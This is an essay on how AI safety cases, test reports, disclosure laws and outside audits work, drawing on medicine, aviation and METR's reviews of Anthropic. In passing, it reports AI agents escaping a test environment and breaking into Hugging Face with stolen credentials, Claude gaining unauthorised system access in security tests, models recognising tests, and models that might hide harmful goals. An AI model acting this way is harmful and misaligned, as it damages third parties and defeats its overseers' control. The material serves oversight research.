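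Many safety cases give no figure, and a phrase such as "very low" could mean one in a thousand to one reader and one in a million to another. Requiring a number for every claim may not solve this. Graydon and Holloway, two NASA researchers, showed in 2017 that proposed methods for calculating confidence in whole arguments can produce implausible results, and readers may not see the guesses behind a precise final percentage.

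It makes more sense to use numbers where there is data, such as the refund agent's error rate, and to describe the remaining doubts in words. The writers can also work out how wrong each estimate would have to be to change the decision. If the agent's true error rate were 2% instead of 1%, the expected loss would double to $20,000 a month, which the shop might be able to afford. If the payment limit failed, the loss could be far larger. The shop should therefore spend more effort checking the limit than estimating the error rate more precisely.

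### Claims that nobody can test

Some claims are hard to check, however carefully the writers state their confidence. "The model has no harmful goals" is one, because a model that hid such goals could give the same test results as one that had none. Automated driving has a milder version of this problem. At a meeting in October 2026, Japan raised concerns about cars in which a single AI model handles everything from recognising objects to choosing a path. These included the difficulty of seeing how such a model makes decisions, reproducing its behaviour and finding the cause of an accident (GlobalAutoRegs, 2026). If no separate part of the software recognises pedestrians, an assessor can't check a claim about that ability on its own.

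The best response is to replace such a claim with one that someone could show to be false. Korbak and colleagues, for example, replace a claim about the agent's intentions with one about whether safeguards stop a version of it that is trying to cause harm. Similarly, an assessor can test whether a driverless car stops for pedestrians without knowing how its software represents them. Some uncertainty remains, because the real agent may find a method that the red team missed, and the car may meet a pedestrian unlike any in the tests. If the case depends on a claim that nobody can replace in this way, the developer can delay the release or narrow the operating conditions, for example by removing the agent's access to secret data.

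Monitoring can then test some of the claims while the system is in use. At the October meeting, the European Commission presented research on *safety performance indicators*, which include warning signs such as near misses as well as crashes. Researchers tested several indicators on records of 1,402 crashes and 5,262 near-crashes. The distance to the vehicle ahead distinguished crashes from normal driving with an AUC of 0.88. A manufacturer that claims its cars keep a safe distance could attach this measure to the claim and set a level that triggers a review. It would first need to check the indicator on its own cars, because a gap that is dangerous for a human driver may be safe for software that reacts faster.

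## What to publish and how to make it checkable

Outsiders can't judge a safety case unless they can see the evidence behind it. If a company publishes only its conclusion, readers have to trust its choice of tests, its counting and its honesty. Medical researchers have spent decades working out what to publish so that others can check a result, and some AI researchers now want developers to follow similar rules.

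### How medical researchers report a trial

The public record of a well-run drug trial begins before the first patient joins. The investigators enter the trial in a register such as ClinicalTrials.gov, stating its endpoints, its planned size and the treatments it will compare. They also write a protocol, a detailed plan for choosing patients, measuring outcomes and analysing results, and ideally publish it. When the trial ends, they report every registered endpoint, including those that showed no benefit, and explain any changes to the plan. If the register lists deaths as the main endpoint but the published paper leads with blood pressure, readers can see the change and ask about it.

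Registration also shows which trials never publish their results. *Reporting guidelines for clinical trial reports for interventions involving artificial intelligence* (Liu, Cruz Rivera and colleagues, 2020) describes a May 2019 search of ClinicalTrials.gov that found 316 registered AI trials, of which 62 were complete and seven of those had published results. Some of the other 55 had probably finished too recently to publish, but without a register outsiders might never have known the 55 existed.

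Investigators can write the report using the CONSORT checklist, which dates from 1996. The 25 items in the 2010 version include how many people the investigators assigned to each group, how many dropped out and why, how many they counted in each result, how large and how certain the effect was, what harms occurred and who paid for the study.

### Checklists for medical AI

CONSORT doesn't cover some details that matter in AI trials, such as which version of a program the trial used. Researchers have therefore written AI checklists for four kinds of document.

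| Checklist | What it covers | What it asks about the AI |
|---|---|---|
| SPIRIT-AI | Protocols for trials | The planned version, inputs and human role, and how investigators will analyse errors |
| CONSORT-AI | Reports of randomised trials | The version used, how investigators handled poor inputs, how people used the outputs, and what errors occurred |
| DECIDE-AI | Early, small-scale use of decision aids with real patients | How staff worked with the system, how it changed during the study, and its errors and malfunctions |
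| STARD-AI | Studies of diagnostic accuracy | Where the data came from, how researchers separated training from testing, and whether accuracy differed between groups of patients |

CONSORT-AI adds 14 items to the general checklist. Each item needed at least 80% of the votes at a meeting of 31 doctors, statisticians, computer scientists, journal editors, patients and others.

Investigators have to report which version of the AI they tested and whether it changed during the trial, as Gemini did in Sierra Leone. They also have to explain how they handled poor or missing inputs. For example, a patient may qualify for a trial but have a scan too blurred for the software to read. If investigators leave out such scans without saying so, the software will look more accurate than it would be in a hospital.

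The items on the human role cover what skills users needed and how the output affected decisions. For a program that estimates the probability of skin cancer, for example, the report should give the probability at which doctors would remove a mole. Investigators must also describe any analysis of the AI's errors, or justify not doing one. Liu and colleagues left out systems that keep learning while in use, because medicine had no real examples at the time.

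### Whether authors follow the checklists

*Concordance of randomised controlled trials for artificial intelligence interventions* (Martindale, Llewellyn and colleagues, 2024) checked 65 AI trials against CONSORT-AI and the general checklist together. The median trial met 90% of the 51 items, so it missed about five. But the items missed most often included some of the most important. Only 20% of the trials met the item on the software version, so readers of the rest couldn't tell whether a product on sale was the one tested. Only 31% met the item on access to the full protocol, which readers need to check the results against the plan. More trials met the items on poor inputs (63%) and errors (77%).

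The ten trials whose authors said they had used the CONSORT-AI checklist satisfied a median of 96% of its items, compared with 84% for trials whose authors mentioned no checklist. This doesn't prove that the checklist helped, because careful authors may be more likely to use it.

Trials in journals that required the general CONSORT checklist satisfied 92% of its items, compared with 81% in journals that required no checklist. The gap was smaller on the AI items, which the general checklist doesn't include, at 86% compared with 79%. Only three of the 52 journals required or recommended CONSORT-AI. The larger gap on the items that journals required suggests that the rule had some effect, though stricter journals may also attract better reports. McGenity, Bossuyt and Treanor (2022), in *Reporting of Artificial Intelligence Diagnostic Accuracy Studies in Pathology Abstracts*, likewise say that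 evidence suggests checklists can make reports more complete, especially when authors know about them.

A complete report can still describe a bad trial. The checklist makes the trial's weaknesses easier to find.

### What developers put in system cards

Developers of general-purpose models have no equivalent of ClinicalTrials.gov, so outsiders seldom know which tests a company ran but did not report. Outsiders rely mainly on system cards, and each company largely decides what to include in them.

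*AI Transparency Atlas* (2025) compares the documentation for models released in 2025. Google's documentation for Gemini 3 has detailed sections on training data, model design and safety tests. xAI's for Grok 4.1 focuses on refusals, resistance to attack and dangerous uses, while Meta's for Llama 4 gives more space to environmental impact and fine-tuning. OpenAI's for GPT-5 describes the most extensive safety tests, including red teaming by several outside organisations. In a wider set of 100 model cards, more than 90% covered technical topics, but often fewer than half covered safety-critical topics.

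Companies also differ in how much they rely on benchmarks. According to Epoch AI's *Do the biorisk evaluations of AI labs actually measure the risk*, automatically graded benchmarks made up about 40% of Anthropic's tests for biological risk, 50% of OpenAI's and 80% of Google DeepMind's. Epoch AI considers benchmarks the only tests whose published results readers can clearly interpret, because companies say too little about the others. But models soon reach top scores on benchmarks, and it is uncertain what those scores imply about real danger.

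Even a clear test result needs an explanation of what it means for safety. *AI companies’ eval reports mostly don’t support their claims*, a critique of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic, objects that their models often score well on tests of dangerous abilities, but the companies usually don't explain why those scores are compatible with safety. A system card without that explanation gives the evidence and conclusion of a safety case but leaves out the argument connecting them. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) finds that many system cards also mention outside testers only in general terms, with little about their methods.

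### The Foundation Model Transparency Index

*The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) is the most systematic comparison of AI companies' openness. It scored 13 companies on 100 kinds of information, from the sources of training data to a model's effects on society. The average score was 40.7, down from 58 in 2024 and close to the 2023 average of 37. IBM scored 95, the highest in the index's history, while xAI and Midjourney each scored 14. Anthropic, Google, Amazon, OpenAI, DeepSeek, Meta and Alibaba were in a middle group that averaged 36.

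Companies said least about training data, computing power, how people use their models and what effects that use has. Most companies published test results, but often without enough detail for anyone else to repeat the tests. None adequately disclosed how much its training data overlapped with the test questions, so readers can't tell how much of a high score came from memorization.

The fall from 58 to 40.7 exaggerates the decline, because the researchers changed many of the 100 items and added companies such as Alibaba and DeepSeek. Still, some companies became more secretive. AI21 Labs published its computing power, energy use and carbon emissions in 2024 but not in 2025. Meta's score halved, and Mistral's fell by more than two-thirds.

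The scores also depend on how much effort companies put into reporting. According to Stanford CRFM's *A comprehensive assessment of the transparency of foundation model developers* (2025), seven companies wrote their own reports for the index, and the researchers compiled the other six from public information. The first group scored considerably higher. The scores measure how much a company discloses, so a company with an unsafe model could still score high.

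### A reporting standard for dangerous-capability tests

*STREAM (ChemBio)* (McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues, 2025), which was written after consultation with 23 experts, is a close counterpart to medicine's checklists. It covers benchmarks that test whether a model could help someone make chemical or biological weapons, though most of its 28 criteria would suit other tests. Under its criteria, a report should explain the threat, the questions and the grading, and identify the exact version of the model and any safeguards active during the test. It should also give the number of runs, the uncertainty and a human score for comparison. The company should say what result would have changed its conclusion and whether it wrote that down in advance, which serves part of the purpose of trial registration.

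*What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?* (Reed, McCaslin and Righetti, 2025) uses STREAM to audit the reports on OpenAI's o3, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4 and Google DeepMind's Gemini 2.5 Pro. Eight of the 23 criteria were fully met by at least one report, and seven were not even partly met by any. No report gave an example question, full details of how testers drew out the model's ability, or a specific result that would have disproved its conclusion.

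Quality also varied within a single report. OpenAI at least partly met 11 of 20 applicable criteria for one o3 test but only 8 of 22 for another. For their best-reported tests, Anthropic met 11 of 23 and Google met 5 of 19.

Missing details can make a comparison between models misleading. OpenAI reported that o3 and an earlier model, o1, both scored 59% on a test of practical virology, which suggests no change in risk. OpenAI used a version in which the model picks one correct answer. The test's makers recommend a harder version, in which the model must find every correct answer. On that version, o3 scored 44% and o1 scored 35%. The easier version may have reached its ceiling and hidden the improvement. OpenAI stated which version it used but did not warn readers that the choice could affect the comparison.

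Google's report compared Gemini 2.5 Pro with earlier Gemini models but not with people. When Reed and colleagues added scores for human experts, the model beat the experts on three of the six tests and was plausibly level with them on the others. The comparison is imperfect because the experts took the harder version of the virology test, but it makes the results look much more serious than they did as a modest gain over the previous Gemini model.

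The companies published these reports before STREAM existed, so the audit is better evidence of what readers were missing in 2025 than of whether companies will follow a standard. All three auditors had helped to write STREAM. They chose reports that were detailed for their time, so other reports were probably worse.

A newer proposal, *Evaluation Cards* (2026), deals more directly with unreported tests. Its card records whether the evaluator tested earlier versions of the model without publishing the results, whether the published results come from the released version, and what legal or strategic limits affected publication. It also records who received the results at each stage. For example, results that a regulator saw only after release couldn't have influenced its view on whether to allow the release.

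### One test reported in full

Suppose a company announces that its health chatbot recognises 97% of medical emergencies. A full report of the test behind that figure might contain these entries.

| What to report | Specimen entry |
|---|---|
| Version | The model of June 3 with its standard instructions, identical to the version planned for release |
| Conditions | English text, default settings, web search off, safety filters on; the first message gives every symptom |
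| Questions | Emergency doctors wrote 200 scenarios, one of which the report prints in full |
| Attempts | Five per scenario, all counted; two earlier versions took the same test and scored 93% and 95% |
| Exclusions | The company removed 12 scenarios before scoring because doctors disagreed about the right answer |
| Result and denominator | 912 correct replies out of 940 (97.0%) |
| Uncertainty | 95% confidence interval of about 95% to 99%, with the 188 scenarios as the independent units |
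| Failures | 28 wrong replies, in 11 scenarios; four scenarios failed all five times, and all four were heart attacks without chest pain |
| Comparison | Nurses recognised 95% of the same emergencies; in a separate test, the chatbot sent 9% of people with minor problems to hospital |
| Who ran it | Company staff ran the test; outside doctors, whom the company paid, graded replies without knowing the version |
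| Decision | The company delayed release, because its rule, set beforehand, was that no scenario may fail every time |

The announcement is accurate, but the same data could support several other scores. The score would be 98% if the company counted a scenario as a success when at least one of the five replies was right, and 94% if it required all five to be right. If it put the 12 disputed scenarios back and the chatbot had failed every attempt at them, the score would be 91%. Readers can choose between these figures only if they know how many attempts were made, which scenarios were excluded and what denominator each score uses.

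The confidence interval also depends on how the company treats replies to the same scenario, which aren't independent. A company that treated all 940 replies as independent would report an interval of about 96% to 98%, half as wide as it should be.

The list of failures may be the most useful entry. Twenty of the 28 wrong replies came from one kind of heart attack, so the risk falls mainly on people who have that kind. A doctor could warn those patients, and engineers would know what to fix. The headline score would be the same if the failures were scattered at random. The entry on conditions shows that every first message was complete, whereas people in Bean and colleagues' study often left out symptoms, so the score may not hold for real users.

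After fixing the problem, the company would need new scenarios, because it has now used these 200 to improve three versions.

Some reports already include such details. In one, SecureBio, which tests models for biological risk, states that it tested the later of two pre-release versions on four benchmarks, with the model's reasoning set to "xhigh". These details help readers judge whether the results apply to the model released to the public.

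### What the law requires

*California SB 53* (AGORA, 2025) and New York's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* (New York State Senate) now set out what developers of the most advanced models must publish, and the EU has a voluntary code. Both state laws apply to models trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations and put extra duties on developers with annual revenue above $500 million.

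| | California's SB 53 | New York's RAISE Act | EU code of practice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start | January 2026 | January 1, 2027 | Published July 2025 |
| Before or at release | Public transparency report | Public transparency report | Report to the EU's AI Office |
| Deadline for reporting incidents | 15 days | 72 hours | 2 days for severe disruption of critical infrastructure; 5 days for a serious cybersecurity breach |
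| Imminent danger to life | 24 hours | 24 hours | Not a separate category |
| Maximum penalty | $1 million | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations | The AI Act sets the fines |

Under both state laws, the transparency report must give the model's release date, languages, intended uses and restrictions. Large developers must also summarise their assessments of catastrophic risk, the results and the involvement of outside evaluators. They can put all this in a system card. Neither law requires denominators, exclusions or the number of attempts, so a company could probably comply while reporting little more than headline scores.

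New York's deadline for reporting incidents is shorter than California's, and it starts as soon as the developer knows enough to reasonably believe that an incident has happened, so a company can't gain time by delaying its formal conclusion. *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026), an alert from the law firm Wiley, calls the 72-hour rule a marked departure from California's law, which New York otherwise copied closely. California lawmakers cut the maximum penalty from $10 million to $1 million before passing their bill, according to an analysis by the California Legislature. A $1 million penalty is small for a company with $500 million in revenue.

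Both states define an incident narrowly. The definition covers harm from a catastrophic risk, which means more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage, from a single event. It also covers deaths and injuries that follow the theft of a model or a loss of control over it, and some cases in which a model deceives its developer. If a chatbot's bad medical advice killed one user, the developer would generally not have to report it. OpenAI would not have had to report the sycophantic GPT-4o update either. These laws will therefore produce little of the information on ordinary harms that is needed for in-service monitoring.

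Much of what companies report will also stay private. California and New York exempt incident reports from public-records laws and will publish only anonymised totals, starting in 2027 and 2028 respectively. Large developers must also submit confidential summaries of the risks from models they use internally, normally every three months. *What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments?* (Charnock, Moreno and colleagues, 2026) recommends disclosing what such models can do, how the company uses them, and what safeguards and oversight apply. It divides this information between public documents and private reports according to the risks of disclosure.

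In Europe, the *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (2025) helps developers meet their duties under the AI Act. The European Commission says the code's safety chapter is relevant only to the few companies with the most advanced models. Signing is voluntary, but CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, explains that regulators will presume that a company following the code complies with the Act.

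artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Overview of the Code of Practice* describes the report that signatories send before release. It covers how they identified, analysed and reduced risks, how the model behaves and what external evaluators found, and they must update it as risks change. BCLP's *The EU's General Purpose AI Code of Practice* gives the incident deadlines. The European report should be more thorough than an American transparency report, but its main reader is the AI Office. Hill (2025), in *EU publishes General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*, reported that the office could enforce the underlying rules from August 2026 for new models and a year later for existing ones.

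### When companies should withhold information

Companies have some good reasons to keep details secret. A full account of a bioweapons test could show a criminal which steps a model can help with. A description of a company's monitoring could help a thief avoid it. The prompts and tools that draw out a model's full ability may be valuable to competitors. Published test questions may enter the training data of later models.

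When details are too dangerous to publish, McCaslin and colleagues recommend that the company show them to an independent body, such as a government AI institute, and print that body's statement in the public report. Reed and colleagues gave full credit for this in their audit. The reviewers should say in the statement what they saw and whether it supports the company's claim, since readers would learn very little from confirmation that a secret document exists.

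Both state laws let companies redact their published documents to protect trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety or national security. Companies must describe what kind of information they removed and why, as far as they safely can, and keep the original for five years. Readers can't check whether the reason is genuine, but they know something is missing, and an investigator can look at the original later.

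To avoid contaminating a test, a company can publish one example question and keep the rest private. Anthropic's report on Claude Opus 4 described a private set of 33 questions on bioweapons without giving an example, so readers couldn't tell whether the questions tested simple facts or the kind of planning an attacker would need. One question, with dangerous words removed if necessary, would have helped. Testers can also put a unique string of characters, known as a canary, in their files. Developers can then filter those files out of training data, and a model that can reproduce the string was probably trained on them.

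A company can publicly commit to a test plan while keeping it secret. Before the test, it puts the questions and pass mark in a file, runs the file through a program that produces a short code called a hash, and publishes the hash. Afterwards it gives the file to a reviewer, who runs the same program. If the company has changed even one character, the hashes won't match, so it can't move the pass mark after seeing the result without the reviewer noticing. The company could still register 20 plans and reveal only the most flattering, so the reviewer needs to see the results of every registered plan.

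Disclosure to a government protects secrets but leaves the public dependent on what officials choose to release. In June 2026, the Wall Street Journal reported that Trump administration officials had told the government's AI testing centre to pause its public reports on models, according to Gizmodo's *White House Defangs AI-Testing Unit at the Worst Possible Time*. Semafor's *White House's AI framework close hold fuels industry concerns* reported that officials told AI companies in August that the government would not publish its framework for voluntary reviews. Some in the industry feared that companies that weren't briefed wouldn't volunteer for a process they knew little about. Partnership on AI's *2026 Transparency Report on Foundation Model Impacts* argues that private disclosure alone can't create the trust and accountability that public reporting does.

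Companies have strong grounds for keeping secret the questions in a bioweapons test and the details of security systems, but weak grounds for withholding the model version, the number of attempts, the exclusions and the confidence interval, which would rarely help an attacker or a competitor. OpenAI and Anthropic published human scores for the virology test, and Google published confidence intervals, so each company would find it hard to argue that what its rivals published is too sensitive to release. IBM's score of 95 shows that a company can publish far more than most do, although its models are less capable than the leading ones and it presumably has fewer dangerous details to protect.

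## Who runs the tests and who decides on release

Readers of a public report can't inspect evidence a company keeps secret or stop a release. An outside body can do both only if it has access to that evidence and the authority to act on it. American regulators of drugs, aircraft and cars differ in how much access and authority they have.

### Approval, delegation and self-certification

In all three industries the maker runs most of the tests. The industries differ in who checks the results and who permits the sale.

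| | Drugs | Aircraft | Cars |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who checks the maker's results | FDA staff | FAA staff, or company employees acting for the FAA | The maker; NHTSA tests a sample of cars already on sale |
| Who permits the sale | FDA | FAA | Nobody; the maker certifies that the car meets federal standards |
| What the regulator can do later | Change the label or withdraw approval | Order repairs or ground the fleet | Order a recall |
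| Main weakness | Slow and expensive | The people checking may work for the maker | The regulator often acts only after people are hurt |

The FDA receives data on individual patients as well as the company's summary, so its statisticians can repeat the analysis. Drug companies pay fees that fund much of this work. But a company owes the fee whether or not the FDA approves its drug, and it can't take its application to a more lenient agency.

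Self-certification works best when a standard sets a measurable test, such as a maximum stopping distance. NHTSA can then buy a car, repeat the test and order a recall if it fails. NHTSA has no such test for how well software drives. Developers of the most capable AI models are in a similar position to carmakers, but have even fewer agreed standards to certify against.

As a compromise, the FAA authorises some of an aircraft maker's employees to check compliance on its behalf while the maker continues to pay them. The FAA doesn't have enough engineers to check every part of an airliner, and the maker's engineers know the design best.

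### What Boeing assumed and the FAA didn't see

The 737 MAX's engines were larger and mounted further forward than those on earlier 737s, which tended to push its nose up in some manoeuvres. Boeing added software called MCAS (Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System) to push the nose down by moving the horizontal tail. At first MCAS acted only in unusual high-speed manoeuvres and needed signals from two kinds of sensor. In 2016 Boeing extended it to low speeds, let it move the tail about four times as far, and made it depend on a single sensor that measured the angle of the oncoming air. If that sensor failed, MCAS could push the nose down repeatedly.

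Boeing's safety assessment assumed that pilots would recognise an unwanted push and correct it within about four seconds. The NTSB reported in 2019 that Boeing had tested this in a simulator by moving the tail, without simulating the sensor failure that would cause the movement. The test therefore left out the other alarms that a failed sensor sets off, including a shaking control column and warnings about airspeed and altitude. The crews of both aircraft that crashed faced several of these alarms at once. According to a House of Representatives committee's 2020 report, one Boeing test pilot took more than ten seconds to respond in a 2012 simulator session and judged the result catastrophic. Boeing didn't share that finding with the FAA.

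The FAA had delegated most of the MAX's certification plans to Boeing by late 2016. The FAA group responsible for pilot training believed that MCAS still acted only at high speed, and agreed to leave it out of the training requirements. The group learned after the first crash that Boeing had extended MCAS to lower speeds. In a 2021 agreement with prosecutors, Boeing admitted that two of its pilots had deceived the FAA about the change, though a jury later acquitted the only one who stood trial. Boeing had promised Southwest Airlines $1 million off each aircraft if the MAX required simulator sessions, so it had a commercial reason to avoid extra training.

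The employees who did the FAA's checking were under pressure too. In a 2016 Boeing survey that a whistleblower gave to the House committee, 39% of respondents said they had perceived potential "undue pressure". The FAA could still have refused to approve the MAX, but it lacked the information that would have given it a reason to.

The FAA grounded the MAX for 20 months. Boeing changed MCAS to compare two angle-of-attack sensors, act only once each time the angle rises too far, and leave pilots enough control to overcome it. Pilots now train for it in simulators. Under the 2020 law, the FAA has to review a maker's assumptions about pilots before delegating checks on critical design features to that maker. The FAA also approves the maker's employees who do these checks, and managers may not interfere with their work.

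Congress let the FAA keep delegating certification work to manufacturers, and the new rules did not prevent every failure. The FAA took over the final certification of each new Boeing 737 MAX in 2019. In January 2024, a panel blew off a MAX in flight because workers had not replaced four bolts. The FAA began returning part of the final certification to Boeing only in September 2025.

An AI regulator that delegated checks would face the same danger when a developer updated a model after its first assessment. The regulator would need to hear about the change and decide for itself whether the earlier evidence still applied. It would also need to test the developer's assumptions about users, as the FAA should have tested Boeing's assumptions about pilots.

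### Auditing AI companies

*Frontier AI Auditing* proposes that private organisations, including non-profits, use confidential evidence to check developers' safety and security claims. Miles Brundage of AVERI, an AI auditing institute, led the paper. Some of his co-authors are at METR and Apollo Research, which could gain work from such a system.

The auditors would examine the whole company, because a model can cause harm before release and its safety depends on monitoring, security and management. They would cover deliberate misuse, unintended behaviour, theft of models or data, and social harms such as addiction to AI.

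The proposal defines four AI Assurance Levels (AALs), which indicate how much confidence an audit deserves. AAL-1 matches the best current practice, in which auditors still rely heavily on what the company tells them. The proposal recommends this level as a minimum for frontier AI. AAL-2 requires access to more confidential information and a broader assessment of the company, and is the near-term goal for the leading developers. Nobody can yet perform an audit at AAL-3 or AAL-4. At AAL-4, auditors could rule out any deception by the company serious enough to affect their conclusions.

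Depending on the level, auditors might need access to a model's internals, its training process, the company's staff, and records of its computing use and management decisions. A few auditors could inspect the most sensitive material on the company's premises under a strict confidentiality agreement. Each conclusion would list the conditions it depends on and would lapse if they changed. For example, a finding that a monitor covers all internal use would lapse if the company gave a new team unmonitored access.

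Smaller AI systems need outside checks too. In *Toward Third-Party Assurance of AI Systems*, Kim, Kuehnert and colleagues (2026) distinguish an audit, which mainly looks for faults in a system's results after release, from assurance, which also examines how people build and manage the system. They tried their assurance method on a company's document-tagging tool and a public agency's tool for allocating housing help, and interviewed six experts. The trials and interviews gave early evidence that the method is usable and can find problems, but the study didn't test whether it makes systems safer.

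### A simulation of the testing market

An evaluator who controls the test questions can keep them from the companies being tested. *The AI Evaluation Ecosystem* (Dave, Truong and colleagues, 2026) simulates how companies and other groups might then respond. The simulation includes six AI companies, an evaluator, a regulator, a media outlet, four types of funder and 51 groups of consumers. Language models make the institutions' strategic decisions in some runs, and simple rules determine them in others. In each of 40 monthly rounds, companies divide their budgets between research, safety and product work, the evaluator publishes scores, and the others react.

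Each company has a level of ability in six areas: reasoning, coding, knowledge, safety, communication and agentic work. A benchmark score is a weighted sum of these abilities plus random error. Consumer satisfaction depends on the same abilities, but with different weights. Companies learn from their scores which abilities the benchmarks reward, so they may invest in abilities that matter less to consumers.

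Suppose a benchmark measures only two abilities, and a model scores 0.9 for reasoning and 0.5 for communication. If the benchmark gives reasoning 80% of the weight, the model's overall score is 0.82. Consumers who give reasoning 40% of the weight get a satisfaction of 0.66, so the benchmark overstates the model's value to them by 0.16.

The researchers tested one remedy, keeping a benchmark's questions and weights private, which makes the test harder to train for. This narrowed the gap between scores and satisfaction on most benchmarks but widened it on a few, since a private test can still measure the wrong thing. In the two-ability example, the gap would halve to 0.08 if the private questions reduced reasoning's weight to 60%, but would grow to 0.22 if they raised it to 95%.

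Dave and colleagues chose many of the weights by hand, and the model's structure partly determines the size of the gap. They present the simulation as a source of hypotheses, not predictions. They didn't use it to test whether independent audits help, although they suggest studying when an evaluator's independence matters.

### What METR saw at Anthropic

Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) includes claims that outsiders have checked. One is that the company's models were unlikely to cause a catastrophe through misalignment, meaning the pursuit of aims their developer didn't intend. Anthropic argued that its models probably couldn't hide strong abilities, that severe misalignment across many situations would probably have shown up already, and that safeguards would probably limit the harm from other kinds of misalignment. *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a summary for security specialists,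 says that the company raised its rating of this risk from "very low" to "low".

*Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026) is METR's assessment of Anthropic's argument that this risk was low. Because the reviewers relied only on Anthropic's internal version of the report, they called their review "relatively lightweight". Their best guess was that the risk was indeed low, but mainly because the models weren't capable enough to cause a catastrophe. They had less confidence in Anthropic's safeguards and alignment training.

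METR called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and wasn't confident that its methods would detect a higher risk. The public version also left out examples that led METR to think Anthropic's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested. METR agreed with Anthropic's conclusion about July's models, but its reason for agreeing will stop applying as models become more capable, which readers couldn't have learned from Anthropic's rating alone.

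METR's later review of another part of the report used much more confidential data. Anthropic had said publicly that AI was speeding up its research, but not yet by a factor of two. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) explains that the private report gave a central estimate just below two and added that the true figure could plausibly be higher. METR calculated 1.97 from one of the company's indicators. The public statement was consistent with that figure, but "about two" would have been more informative. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agrees that the risk of catastrophe from July's models was low, but finds it plausible that the models had already crossed Anthropic's early-warning threshold.

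Readers can't check most of the reasoning behind METR's own estimate of the speed-up in AI R&D at Anthropic. According to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative, saying this evidence could help other developers move faster. METR's agreement with Anthropic did let it disclose that redactions had affected the evidence and describe them in general terms.

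Preparing for an outside review can itself reveal problems. In July 2026 Anthropic disclosed three incidents in which Claude had gained unauthorised access to other organisations' systems during security tests. Staff had found them by searching about 141,000 transcripts. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) reports that the company found a fourth incident in August, in a set of transcripts that the search had missed, while gathering material for METR. The company then searched about 481 million transcripts and found no others as serious.

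### Evaluators inside the company

METR's access has varied widely. Before the release of Claude Mythos 5.1, METR (2026) received scores on 212 benchmarks, answers to a questionnaire, one staff interview and ten business days to run a few tests. Anthropic didn't pay for the evaluation, but it could edit METR's summary.

Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that testing a finished model comes too late, because a company may already have used it internally for months. A model may also recognise the test, and outsiders who see only the model can't judge the company's monitoring. Apollo wants evaluators to work inside the company with the same access as employees, and hopes to do this work itself. Its argument is still sound for any harm that can happen before release.

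In October 2026 Anthropic gave six METR employees equipment, office space and access to internal tools. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) says that evaluators shouldn't own shares in the company or depend on it financially. Boero's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s’installent chez Anthropic* (2026) reports that the company can't veto METR's conclusions. But Anthropic can require some redactions, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026).

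Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, compared embedded evaluators to the government supervisors who work inside banks. In *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, SE Gyges (2026) replies that METR has too few staff and close social ties to AI companies, and that Anthropic can take away any authority it has. The last objection is the strongest, because Anthropic chose to admit METR and could later withdraw its access, whereas a bank can't remove its supervisors.

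### The dismissals at OpenAI

Evaluators also depend on employees who are willing to talk to them. In July 2026 a group of OpenAI's agents escaped from a test environment and used stolen credentials to break into the servers of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. OpenAI brought in METR to investigate, and METR published a detailed report in August.

In October OpenAI fired three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni. Chan (2026), in *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks*, reported both sides. OpenAI said an investigation had found that they broke clear policies on handling sensitive information, and that the firings "were not about safety concerns or speaking out". Korbak said the company had told him he was fired for how he communicated with METR, but had given no details. He said talking to METR was his job. The three also wrote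 that Balesni had removed sensitive details from material before sharing it outside the company. They feared that the way OpenAI communicated about the dismissals would discourage open disagreement about safety.

Nobody has published enough evidence to settle which account is right. A company can have good reasons to punish employees who share secrets carelessly, even with an evaluator. But employees who don't know what they may share will probably tell evaluators less. Companies could reduce this problem by agreeing on written disclosure rules with the evaluator beforehand, and by letting someone other than the employee's manager decide disputed cases. Aviation's confidential reporting system works partly because staff know in advance which disclosures it protects.

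### Who can stop a release in the United States

No American law requires developers to get a licence before releasing a general-purpose model. A June 2026 executive order called for a voluntary framework under which companies would give the government access to their top models up to 30 days before release. The order disclaims any licensing requirement.

Government review of AI models is voluntary, but on June 12 the Commerce Department used export controls to force Anthropic to withdraw its two most advanced models, which returned on July 1. OpenAI initially limited the release of GPT-5.6 at the government's request. Lawfare's *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System* (2026) calls this licensing in practice. A company has little freedom to refuse a voluntary review if it believes the government may block its model afterwards.

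The arrangement still lacks much of what makes drug licensing predictable. A drug company knows what evidence the FDA wants and gets a formal decision. In early November, the administration was still keeping its AI testing framework secret, according to The Information, so outsiders couldn't tell what a model had to do to pass or whether officials treated companies equally.

Illinois's SB 315, signed in July 2026, is the first state law to require annual independent audits of large frontier developers, according to the law firm Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026). The audits start in 2028. California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act require public reports but no such audits. An audit can expose a false safety claim, but it won't stop a release unless a regulator, court or customer acts on the findings.

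Congress could replace state rules with federal ones, and Anthropic shared a draft bill that would have done so for significant parts of state law. The critic Nathan Calvin objects in *Anthropic Versus Anthropic* (Mowshowitz, 2026) that the bill would also have made it very hard for the federal government to block a dangerous model. Amodei accepted that the company could have handled the matter better but defended its wider record on safety.

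### Expertise, secrecy, delay and independence

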